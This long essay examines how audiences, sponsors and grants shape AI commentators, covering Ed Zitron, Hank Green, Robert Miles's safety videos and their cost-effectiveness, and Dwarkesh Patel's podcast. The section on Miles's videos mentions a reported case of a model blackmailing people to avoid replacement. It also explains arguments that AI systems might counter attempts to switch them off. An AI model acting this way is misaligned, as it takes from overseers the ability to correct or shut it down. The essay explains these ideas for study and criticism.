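Sceptics also refer their audiences to one another. Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, which sells advertising and is carried by The Nation (2024), had Zitron as a guest soon after Better Offline began. Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, lists both Marx and Zitron among the writers her readers might like. A sceptic who changed their mind might therefore lose these introductions as well as some subscribers. The introductions also help people who already distrust technology companies find several writers who agree with them, as would happen if audiences were selecting creators who share their views.

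### What studies of feedback and payment have found

Gurwinder Bhogal popularized the idea of audience capture in a 2022 essay, "The Perils of Audience Capture". His main example was Nicholas Perry, a slim vegan violinist who became famous on YouTube as Nikocado Avocado by eating enormous meals and gained a great deal of weight. Bhogal argued that viewers' rewards can gradually replace a person's identity with the character they enjoy. Perry complicated the example in September 2024, when he revealed that he had lost about 250 pounds while posting old footage. His audience had shaped what he published, but by then it had much less influence over how he lived, and viewers couldn't tell this from his videos.

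For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues used software to detect outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 participants on a simulated Twitter pointed the same way. The researchers controlled the feedback in these experiments, so the result could not be explained just by outrageous news producing both the anger and the likes.

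The researchers also found that people copied the norms of those around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to feedback on their own posts. A creator surrounded by angry readers may therefore stay angry without being rewarded for any particular essay. However, few of these users earned a living from their tweets, and people can express more outrage without changing their opinions.

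*Right-Wing YouTube: A Supply and Demand Perspective*, by Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips, offers an explanation closer to selection. It proposes that an audience for extremist views already existed and that YouTube had made it easy for creators to serve that audience. Many commentators had instead blamed YouTube's recommendations for turning ordinary viewers into extremists. In Munger and Phillips's data on conservative political channels, viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, which fits poorly with a system that steadily pushes people to the far right. However, these are totals for a whole market, so they cannot show whether any one creator moved towards the audience.

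The study of YouTube and Patreon does follow individual creators. Andres and colleagues had data on 11,371 video creators, 85% of whom linked to YouTube at some point. Their comparison of the two groups uses a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = change among creators on both sites − change among creators only on Patreon

Suppose the first group went from 2.0 paid posts a month to 3.0, while the second went from 2.0 to 2.4. The estimated effect would be 0.6 posts, because 0.4 of the rise would probably have happened anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and they moved together before December 2017.

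Creators on both sites posted more for paying members but no more for the public. The rise in toxicity came from the larger number of members-only titles, since the average title became no more toxic. So when income from members became relatively more important, creators shifted towards members-only posts without changing their tone, at least in the little text the researchers could see. This is evidence against a strong form of audience capture, though the study covered only about eight months after the change.

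Most of these creators also had little income to lose. The median creator had 10 paying members, and the median income among those who disclosed it was $54 a month. The averages were much higher, at 84 members and $321 a month, because a few creators had far more members and income than the rest. Paying audiences can put financial pressure on only this small minority, though these are the creators with the most listeners.

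### The backlash against Hank Green

Hank Green is one of the best-known science educators on YouTube, with about 32 million subscribers across his channels. In late July 2026, viewers heard him say "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase chatbots often produce, in a video about human language. Many suspected that AI had written his script. Green denied this but admitted that he had used AI for research (Cobb, 2026, *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning*).

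Green said on X that he had made up the line on the spot in reply to a guest, and deleted the post after a hostile response, according to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026). He then wrote a longer apology on Reddit, still denying that AI had written the script or the line. *'I'm mortified'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had relied "too heavily on AI as a research aid" and that this had harmed his work. He said he would pause his personal channel and two daily word puzzles.

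Green had broken an unwritten rule. A researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) took the case as confirmation that many YouTubers follow ethical standards they have never formalised. In Green's case, viewers enforced them. Green, who did not mention money, wrote that he was most scared of "ruining myself for people", and that he had always believed his audience was "more likely to be right than I am".

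In Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, Joe Hanson, who hosts the science series Be Smart, advises creators to be open about using AI, listen to how their audience reacts and treat the reaction as the answer. This is an unusually frank statement of the attitude that makes audience capture possible. The advice is sensible when the question is what viewers will tolerate, but it would be a poor way to decide whether AI is dangerous.

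But Green changed his conduct much more than his opinions. In the same apology he told readers that they probably disagreed with him about whether people should use AI at all, and that he was "not a pure AI-hater". He may also have been persuaded by good arguments that the critics were right about his research, which would not be audience capture. The affair had little to do with AI risk, a subject Green had already covered in a sponsored episode of his series SciShow. It does show how fast an audience can change the way a creator works. The Patreon study could not show as much about the effect of payment.

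### Capture or selection?

The dates in Zitron's record support the selection explanation, at least for his main opinion. His year-end note for 2024 lists a podcast, a book deal and a public relations firm among his work, but no paid newsletter. He was already predicting that an AI bubble would burst and that tens of thousands of people would lose their jobs. Paid subscriptions came later, so they can't have created that position, though they may make it harder to abandon.

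There is better evidence that readers influenced his tone and choice of subject. In the same note, Zitron wrote that a year earlier he had not felt confident writing about large technology companies. He then published long attacks on them, and his subscriber count more than doubled. Whenever he worried that he had been too harsh or emotional, he said, readers responded with "an outpouring of support". He called the harshest of these essays his favourite thing he had ever written. This resembles what Brady and colleagues measured on Twitter, but it comes from Zitron's own account, and he might have grown bolder anyway as he learned the subject.

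The case for selection seems even stronger with Marcus, who was criticising neural networks in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, two decades before he had a newsletter to sell. Any influence his subscribers have had would be on how often he returns to the subject and how forcefully he claims to have been right.

The same test applies to Liron Shapira, who makes Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show funded by viewers and donors. Shapira argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone, and puts the chance at roughly 50%. He held this sort of view well before he started the show in 2024, having long followed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the idea that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. So his audience did not create his alarm any more than Zitron's created his scepticism. But like Zitron, Shapira has a product built around his view. If he came to think the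 risk was 2%, he could hardly keep the show's name, and donors who give to spread the warning would have little reason to continue. Inviting opponents helps, since his audience hears the other side at length, but he would still face these problems if a guest persuaded him.

Michał Zalewski, a computer security expert whom Luu quotes, thinks writers in general face this pressure, and that a provocative opinion can eventually become a personal brand that the writer can't give up. Luu agrees that the incentive exists but not that everyone must follow it. His counterexample is Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI in a measured way, lives partly on sponsorship and probably has more readers among programmers than Zitron does. Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast also has sponsors, has changed his views on AI in public. Neither depends mainly on people who pay to hear one conclusion, so their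 cases are weak evidence of what would happen to Zitron or Shapira if they changed their minds.

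## Robert Miles: a small channel that people in AI safety name as their way in

Robert Miles has been explaining the dangers of advanced AI on YouTube for about ten years. According to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024), his own channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024. That is less than half as many as Species has now. But when Marcus Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

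If those answers are typical, a creator with a modest audience can matter a lot by reaching a few people who then change careers. Miles has less reason than Spartz to care about clicks, because his money comes from donations and grants.

### What the videos teach

Many of Miles's viewers found him on Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel about computer science where he has often appeared. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) grant report, Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, noted that these videos often passed 100,000 views. This was true even for subjects such as corrigibility, a word Miles coined for whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

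His own channel goes further into the theory. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same steps, such as gaining resources and stopping anyone from switching the system off. The blackmail Anthropic reported is the sort of behaviour this idea predicts, since a model can't pursue its goal once somebody has replaced it. Inner misalignment occurs when training produces a system with a different goal from the one its designers intended.

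In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles explained the danger of AI by comparison with AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. AlphaGo acts only on the board, so a person who plays against it can lose only a game. But if a system acted in the real world and pursued a goal people didn't share, it could anticipate and counter its makers' attempts to switch it off or change its goal, just as AlphaGo anticipates and counters an opponent's moves.

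Miles thinks a bad outcome is the default, but he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on that belief. He says that AI will have enormous effects and that nobody has a convincing technical explanation of why current methods will produce systems that reliably do what people want. A viewer who doubts that machines will scheme against their makers could still accept this argument.

### Donations, grants and what they reward

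Miles told Clearer Thinking that "YouTube is not a source of income for me" and that he treats the site as free video hosting. He thinks advertising harms science programmes because it rewards only audience size. Patreon supporters and a grant let him concentrate on quality instead. He tries to make the best video on each subject, often abandons one halfway through, and publishes irregularly, although he knows YouTube favours regular uploads. This funding protects him from the pressure that led Spartz to retitle a failing video, but it probably also leaves him with fewer viewers.

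The Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations for work on risks to humanity's future, gave Miles the $60,000 grant in September 2020. It had funded him before. Habryka liked that Miles wanted to interest future researchers rather than simply reach the largest possible audience, which is what an advertiser would mostly want.

But Habryka also praised Miles's content for presenting AI safety as mainly a technical problem, not a moral or political one. He praised Miles for asking researchers at places such as DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, which concepts needed better explanations. Still, there is no sign that the hope of another grant changed what Miles said. Miles paid for his early work himself and thinks he first asked for funding in 2018, so the fund seems to have chosen someone who was already making what it wanted.

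### What a dollar spent on Miles bought

Abramovitch's study first appeared as *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* in the newsletter of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. His collaborator, Austin Chen of Manifund, wrote in the introduction that AI safety videos were among the platform's most popular projects and that Manifund might support more of them. Both men therefore had a stake in the answer, though they published their data and asked for corrections.

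The study multiplies minutes watched by scores for audience quality, fidelity and alignment, then divides by cost. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world, and Abramovitch expected most channels to score between 1 and 10. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. As a rough check, he and Chen compared viewers' incomes with the world average. An average American would score about 7 by that measure, but they would rather reach a poor computer science student than a well-paid property developer.

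Abramovitch measured fidelity against the average Miles video, which scores 1. Another video scores 0.25 if someone would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles.

When Abramovitch published, he had not heard from Miles, so he estimated the watch time and cost. He used a script to multiply each video's views by its length and assumed that people watched a third of it, which gave 31.6 million minutes. He put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, so each dollar bought 31.6 minutes. Miles's audience scored 12 and his fidelity was 1 by definition, so with the maximum alignment score of 1, the result would be about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 per dollar, not counting the cost of making it.

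Miles then replied in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the study's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Viewers had spent 46.4 million minutes on his own channel. He estimated another 97.3 million for his Computerphile videos about AI, or 74.8 million without the earliest ones, which he made before he had funding. The total was 121 to 144 million minutes. He put his grants at about $300,000. By his reckoning, the study had overestimated his funding by a factor of 3.3 and underestimated his viewer minutes by a factor of 3.8 to 4.5, so it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

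Much of that increase depends on what to include. These are the minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality:

| Viewing counted | Minutes (millions) | If the cost was $1 million | If the cost was $300,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's own channel | 46.4 | 46 | 155 |
| Own channel and later Computerphile videos | 121.2 | 121 | 404 |
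| Own channel and all Computerphile videos about AI | 143.7 | 144 | 479 |

The $1 million includes a value for the time Miles worked without pay. Michaël Trazzi objected to the same treatment of The Inside View's TikTok account, which had received four weeks of funding at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work and put the cost at $26,000. Abramovitch argued that creators could otherwise improve their scores by not paying themselves, and that most will want a salary eventually. He had applied the rule to everyone, and it badly hurt the scores of Species and Doom Debates too.

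A donor who wants to know what past grants achieved should use the grant figure of about $300,000, while someone deciding whether to spend ten years as Miles did should count the ten years. The grant figure is rough because Miles hadn't kept track, got the total from an AI research tool, and had spent some of the money on other projects. Neither figure includes what Computerphile spent on its own videos, so the bottom two rows credit Miles's funders with viewing that Computerphile helped pay for.

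None of these numbers measures what a donor's next dollar would buy. Abramovitch acknowledged that he was measuring past averages, and that he really wanted viewers to think harder, change careers or write to their governments. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when the aim is to prevent malaria. Another ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Miles, with 7, far behind Trazzi's TikTok clips, with 217. That ranking used Abramovitch's original costs, but it shows how much a preference for long videos contributed to Miles's score.

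### What 50 people in San Francisco can and can't tell us

The score of 12 for Miles's audience came largely from conversations. Over three days, Abramovitch questioned friendly-looking people at Mox, a San Francisco venue where Manifund was considering training video creators, and at an event called Taco Tuesday. About 46 of the 50 answers came from these conversations, and the rest came from acquaintances in AI safety whom he messaged.

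He varied the wording, but asked roughly who people's favourite AI safety creator was or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Several other names came up, most often The Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Dwarkesh Patel never came up, although Trazzi thought his podcast was popular with this crowd. People evidently didn't think of Patel as an "AI safety YouTuber", so the question partly measured who fits that label rather than who had influenced them most.

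Trazzi similarly objected that people naturally think of Miles first because he was the first person to make this kind of video, was nearly the only one for about eight years, and appears on camera, whereas a team makes Rational Animations. Trazzi agreed that 50 identical answers deserved some weight, but doubted that they justified rating Miles's audience three times as highly as that of Rational Animations, whose audience scored 4.

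Trazzi also suspected that Abramovitch had reasoned backwards, inferring that people who watch Miles are valuable from the fact that valuable people watch him. If 1,000 people work in AI safety, 300 of them have watched Miles, and he has had a million viewers, then 30% of the field has watched him but only 0.03% of his viewers have joined it. To rate Miles's audience, Abramovitch would need the second percentage, both for Miles and for other channels. Abramovitch replied that Computerphile attracts young people who like difficult technical problems, the sort of people he wants to reach. That is plausible, but it's a separate argument, and the conversations at Mox provide little evidence for it.

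The three careers are better evidence because they concern something viewers did. Three out of 50 is 6%, but even in a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and this sample was far from random. Abramovitch also didn't look for people who work in AI safety, so nobody knows how many of the 50 did. If only ten did, three would be a very large share.

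His two accounts of the three differ slightly as well. In the study he wrote that a few people had careers in AI safety "at least partially due to his videos", and in the comments he wrote that three worked in the field because of them. The first version is weaker and probably safer. Trazzi has met quite a few people who discovered AI safety through The Inside View, so Miles isn't the only creator with such testimony.

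### How people say they entered the field

The most relevant survey is from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly known as Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four greatest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists the common answers, including these:

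| Influence | Share naming it |
| --- | --- |
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| The website LessWrong | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

The published table includes no video channels or independent podcasts, and its smallest entries had five mentions each. The table may not be complete, but if it is, fewer than 2% named Miles. The grantmaker who wrote the article still lists him, along with Yudkowsky and Alexander, among creators whose work has influenced careers.

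The survey has its own biases. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, many of which it funds, and the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. The 2024 EA Survey, which covers people in effective altruism, gives an idea of how much recruitment can matter. In that survey, 15.8% of respondents had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, but the share fell to 11.5% without the respondents whom 80,000 Hours had sent.

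Personal contacts were the most common introduction to effective altruism in that survey, at 17.9%, and books, articles and blog posts accounted for 12.7%. Podcasts introduced 8.3% of men and 4.4% of women, while videos other than TED talks introduced only 2% of men and 0.4% of women. About half of the people who had come through a podcast named the same show, Sam Harris's Making Sense. Joining effective altruism isn't the same as working on AI, and the movement's members may like reading more than most people do, but these figures offer little support for the idea that video is a main route in.

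There is also little clear evidence that recruiting through YouTube works. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, advertised its summer 2023 places on Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels and on Twitter. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, the organisers expected these advertisements to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not yet seen a "massive influx". Applications were still open, so more may have come later. 80,000 Hours cut its spending on YouTube sponsorship after an internal analysis of the sponsorship's impact, but also launched its own video programme.

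In 2020, Habryka gave Miles much more credit, writing that he wouldn't be surprised if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because people often hear about a problem years before they decide to work on it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes public communication as often someone's first introduction to the subject, and student groups and events as helping people take the next steps.

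Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, is an example of how long it can take to enter the field. He found LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He then attended a summer camp, made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge, spoke to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and nearly took a job at Jane Street before trying three AI safety internships. If he had found the subject through a video, he might well have left the video out of a list of four influences. Nanda is one of nine people profiled at length in the Coefficient Giving article, none of whom credits a video. However, the author chose them to illustrate the value of programmes like the ones she funds.

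Miles has suggested another reason surveys might undercount him. He told Clearer Thinking that people like to name the most impressive source they can, so they mention a book when they actually watched a video about it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the concern is fair for any survey that relies on memory.

The programmes could find out more. MATS surveyed its former participants in 2025 and got 123 replies, but it asked what the programme had done for them, not how they first became interested in AI safety. It had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. If it asked all of them where they first heard the arguments and what later persuaded them to apply, it would have a far better sample than Mox or its own successful graduates.

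### Do Miles's recruits learn one view of the problem?

Miles mostly teaches viewers to think of AI as an agent pursuing a goal, and of safety as the technical task of giving it the right goal and keeping it under control. Someone who learned about AI risk only from him might see research as the natural response and give less thought to company incentives, regulation or deliberate misuse. The fund that paid him liked this emphasis, and Abramovitch used his videos as the standard for judging how well other creators explain things. So a new creator seeking a grant might have good reason to explain AI risk the way Miles does.

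In 2021 Miles was also building a community in which his judgement counted for more than anyone else's. He had noticed that many viewers enjoyed the videos but did nothing further about the subject, so he set up a chat group, at first for about 100 of his Patreon supporters. A bot called Stampy brought them questions from his YouTube comments. Members drafted answers and put stamps on the ones they liked, and Stampy posted answers on YouTube once they had enough stamps. Members whose own answers had earned many stamps had higher scores, which made their stamps count for more. Miles fixed his own score at 1 because he wanted the system to reflect his idea of a good answer.

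This was a sensible way to prevent bad answers from going out under his name. It also gave more influence to members who agreed with Miles, or with people he agreed with. That could make a group's views more uniform even if every member were honest and open to argument.

But Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the orthogonality thesis, had made many of the same arguments before Miles. In the Coefficient Giving survey, 11% of people named Yudkowsky's writing as a main influence and another 4% named Bostrom's. If AI safety researchers think too much alike, Yudkowsky and Bostrom probably contributed more to that than Miles did.

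Recruits don't always accept every idea they're introduced to. Aric Floyd, who presents AI in Context, left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety was important but less convinced that theoretical research was the way to achieve it. Nobody seems to have checked whether Miles's viewers are as selective. Researchers could ask people who entered the field through his videos how they think AI is most likely to go wrong, and compare their answers with those of people who entered in the same year by other routes.

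Habryka had a related worry when he recommended the grant. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that growing the field at that time would be bad, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make coordination harder. He trusted Miles to be careful about how he introduced people to the subject, and to respond appropriately if growth turned out to be harmful.

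## Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and opinion inside the AI industry

Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast reaches many people who already work in the field, whereas Robert Miles's videos mostly reach people before they enter it. Patel's guests have included the heads of Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Unlike Miles, he depends on income from selling sponsorship to companies that want to reach his listeners in the field.

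### What sponsors pay for

In June 2024 Patel asked his listeners about their income, the budget they controlled and the most expensive thing they had helped their employer buy. The survey form for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) was frank about why: "Also I gotta learn this stuff to show potential sponsors". More than 660 people replied, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sponsor the podcast* page now advertises the results:

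| Respondents who | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Work in AI | 45.1% |
| Plan to work in AI | 18.8% |
| Are engineers | 40.8% |
| Are researchers | 24.3% |
| Are chief executives | 14.5% |
| Control a yearly budget above $1 million | 18.2% |
| Have got their company to buy something worth over $100,000 | 23.7% |

Patel found these people through his Twitter account, which he acknowledges may have biased the sample. People who follow a host on Twitter and then fill in his survey are probably keener, and more likely to work in technology, than his typical listener. But a sponsor can do well even if the true shares are much lower, because:

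Customers needed = price of the advertisement ÷ profit per customer

If an advertisement costs $50,000 and reaches 200,000 people, a company that makes $50 on each mattress needs 1,000 buyers, or one listener in 200, to cover the cost. A company that makes $50,000 on each software contract needs one buyer, and a firm that would pay $50,000 to find the right engineer needs one hire. One Jane Street advertisement on the Dwarkesh Podcast invited listeners to enter a data science competition.

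In a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he had hundreds of thousands of listeners and that advertising was becoming "quite lucrative", though he gave no revenue figure. He turned down most potential sponsors and spent a day or more on each 60-second ad, including the negotiation, script and retakes. He wondered whether to spend that time on material for paying subscribers instead. A reader of his newsletter warned him that if he added a paywall, guests might be less willing to travel for a tenth of the audience.

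The podcast nearly ended before it attracted sponsors. Patel began working on it full time with $10,000 from one of his few hundred listeners, later received another small grant, and wrote that he "was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years".

### The interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about the approach of AGI. On the same day, Patel released *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a conversation of more than four hours in which he introduced his guest as a friend.

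Aschenbrenner's forecast began with a trend. The computing power used to train the largest AI systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, which means multiplying by the square root of 10 (about 3.2) each year, or by 10 every two years. He extended that line to 2030:

| Year | Power for the largest training cluster | Chips (equivalent to Nvidia's H100) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
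| 2024 | 0.1 gigawatts | 100,000 | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | 1 million | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | 10 million | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | 100 million | A trillion |

The last cluster would use more than 20% of the electricity produced in the US. Aschenbrenner thought models would be smarter than most college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and as smart as the best experts by 2027 or 2028.

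He also expected gains from what he called unhobbling, which meant removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could usefully reason for a few hundred tokens, or about three minutes of thought for a person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute. A few million tokens would be several months of working time. A model that could stay on course for that long would be more like a remote colleague than a chatbot.

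Patel questioned much of this. He cited Mark Zuckerberg's doubts about whether anyone could supply enough electricity. When Aschenbrenner suggested that Microsoft could earn $100 billion a year by selling a $100-a-month AI service to a third of its Office subscribers, Patel said that was a lot to charge so many of them. He also asked why long reasoning should be easy to add to a model when evolution had taken so long to produce it. Aschenbrenner guessed that adding it would take six months to three years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September.

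The forecast that AI would be able to work like a remote colleague has done less well so far, though its deadline has not passed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

### Did the episode matter, or only the essay?

Patel's episode page linked to the essays, so some of their readers must have come from the podcast. But most of the visible response was to the text. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024), linked first to the essays and then to the episode, which he said he hadn't heard. Aschenbrenner spoke at a Stanford seminar that September, and the abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) summarises the essays. A long Fortune profile (2025) describes founders, investors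 and national security officials passing the essays around, and mentions the podcast as "tied to the launch".

The episode can't have won over the fund's first investors either, because they had committed before the public could listen. Patel named the main backers of the investment firm Aschenbrenner was starting in his introduction: the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Graham Duncan, a hedge fund veteran who also invested, told Fortune that he found Aschenbrenner's "paper provocative".

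The episode did become a source for Aschenbrenner's personal story and his sales pitch. More than a year later, Fortune drew on it for his memories of working for the charity of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, his account of his dismissal from OpenAI, and his remark that an investor might "make 100x" if markets suddenly took AGI seriously. He told Patel that the real reason for his dismissal was a memo criticising OpenAI's security. OpenAI disputes this and said it had fired him for leaking information.

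The episode also had its own audience. Patel reported in a progress update that it was more popular than his interviews with some famous chief executives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the episode deserved separate treatment, so he followed a post of quotations from the essays with *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). Visitor records from the essays' website could show how many readers Patel sent there, but not how many would have found the essays anyway.

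### What happened to the fund and the policy argument

Aschenbrenner's fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. It later grew to more than $20 billion. In July 2026, losses on AI-related shares forced it to sell most of its publicly traded investments to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the fund returned in August with a $400 million bet. By November it managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

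The crisis is weak evidence of whether his forecast of AGI was right, because the fund had borrowed to invest. An investor who borrows $2 for every $1 of their own loses everything if the shares fall by a third, even if the shares later triple.

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would determine which country was most powerful, that AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China, and that the US government would have to take a leading role. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The recommendation closely resembles his argument, but other people had been making similar arguments, and the resemblance doesn't show that the commissioners got the idea from him, let alone from a podcast.

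Some AI safety researchers thought Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a pitch to investors. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with him at OpenAI and admired the essays, worried that people who wanted to speed up AI whatever the consequences would use them. Patel also expressed doubts later in 2024, writing that he had no idea what was happening in China and didn't think AI researchers did either, although the idea of a race with China was essential to their worldview. He planned a trip there to find out more.

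### Doubts about rapid progress

A year after the Aschenbrenner interview, Patel published the essay "Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner". He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. The models often did a task fairly well on the first attempt, but they didn't improve with practice as an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written advice for the next. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn a job as easily as a person does.

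Two guests then gave such doubts more authority. In September 2025 Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, who had shared the Turing Award in computing for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, so it has no real goal and gets no feedback when it is wrong. Patel replied that imitating people could still give a system a good starting point for learning from experience, and developed this objection in a later essay.

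In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI agents still lacked several abilities an employee needs, including the ability to keep learning, and that they had been of little use in his latest coding project. Responding to Sutton, he argued that evolution equips animals with a great deal from the start, and that training on text is a crude way to give a model something similar.

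The interviews spread well beyond Patel's usual listeners. Gary Marcus told his newsletter's readers that even Sutton had given up on relying purely on language models. Karpathy sided less clearly with the sceptics. He wrote on X that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at a typical San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is making progress. In January 2026 he said that agents did about 80% of his coding. His opinion of agents had changed a lot in three months, though this doesn't contradict his estimate that AGI is a decade away.

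### Why Patel changed his mind

In November 2026 Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, in which he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He wrote that earlier in the year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

His argument depends on a difference between mathematics and AI research. AI had become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, but mathematicians mainly want new concepts, and solving many problems doesn't necessarily produce them. AI companies mainly want more efficient training and more capable models, and they can measure both. A tireless AI that is good at connecting existing ideas would therefore be even more useful to them than to mathematicians. He also cited the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic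 and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because of AI.

Patel stands by much of his 2025 argument, including that models are worse than people at almost everything because they can't learn on the job. But he now sees AI research as an exception, and expects automated researchers to remove the weakness. That depends mainly on whether researchers can define success in general intelligence as clearly as in mathematics. Cindy Wu, a critic on X, replied that most of the work is in defining a good measure and collecting data that models can't exploit to get undeserved high scores. Patel answered that several good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another reader, who uses AI at work every day, said he was seeing nothing like what Patel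 described.

Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts, including Patel's, were moving in the right direction. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of the forecasters seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously" and should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

Audience capture does not easily explain these changes. In 2025, Patel told San Francisco's AI engineers that AGI was further off than they thought, which was unlikely to please them. His 2026 essay is closer to the prevailing mood, but it gives reasons that anyone can check. His friends and colleagues may have influenced him more than his listeners did. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario that Patel's podcast had introduced the year before, helped with significant parts of the essay. Patel also based part of its argument on conversations with Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at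 Anthropic.

The podcast still presents other opinions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Eleven days earlier, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year and called on AI companies to pause part of their research.

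### Sponsors, famous guests and hard questions

Patel's listeners seem to care little about fame, judging by his own figures. His most popular guest was Sarah Paine, a historian few listeners had heard of, and a highly technical episode with two AI researchers was more popular than his two earlier interviews with famous chief executives. But his sponsor page lists his famous guests and quotes praise from several, including Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Famous guests apparently help him sell advertisements even when they don't attract more listeners.

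Expert listeners should also reward accuracy, at least on subjects they know. A host who misunderstood how companies train models would quickly lose engineers' respect, which is part of what sponsors pay for. But nobody can check a forecast for 2030 before a sponsor's contract ends. Sponsorship therefore probably rewards technical competence and access to important people much more than good forecasting.

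AI developers also sponsor the podcast. Google is a long-term sponsor, and two September 2026 episodes about AI improving itself, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* and *Noam Brown*, carried advertisements for Grok Bot, an AI agent from xAI. In the first, Patel said his team used Grok Bot "as a producer" to match his notes to the transcript of a rough cut. This doesn't contradict his later complaint that AI can't edit his videos, but it means he was being paid to praise one AI product while also making independent judgments about how capable AI was.

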